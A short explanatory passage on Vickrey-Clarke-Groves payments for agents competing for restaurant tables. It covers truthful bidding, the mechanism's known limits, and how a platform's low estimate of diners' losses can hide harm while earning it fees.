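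Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, each party does best by reporting its true value. Suppose two parties value the last table at 10 and 7. The first gets it and pays 7, the value the other party loses. Claiming 12 wouldn't change the price, and claiming 6 would lose the first party a table worth 10 that it could have had for 7. But Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that auctions of this type are vulnerable to collusion and require bidders to trust the auctioneer. Kwon and colleagues also cite a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts, which implies that mechanisms of this kind are guaranteed in general to optimise only a weighted sum of the participants' own payoffs, and not a goal such as equality.

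Even when participants report honestly, the diners' losses are left out because diners don't submit reports. Somebody has to estimate those losses, and the estimate can determine whether the platform intervenes. In the variant where joint aggression gives each agent 4, a platform that puts the diners' loss at 0.9 per aggressive agent calculates a welfare of 6.2 for joint aggression and 6 for joint restraint, so it sees no reason for a charge. With the true loss of 2 per aggressive agent, welfare under joint aggression is only 4. A platform that earns a fee on every reservation, including phantom ones, profits from the lower estimate.
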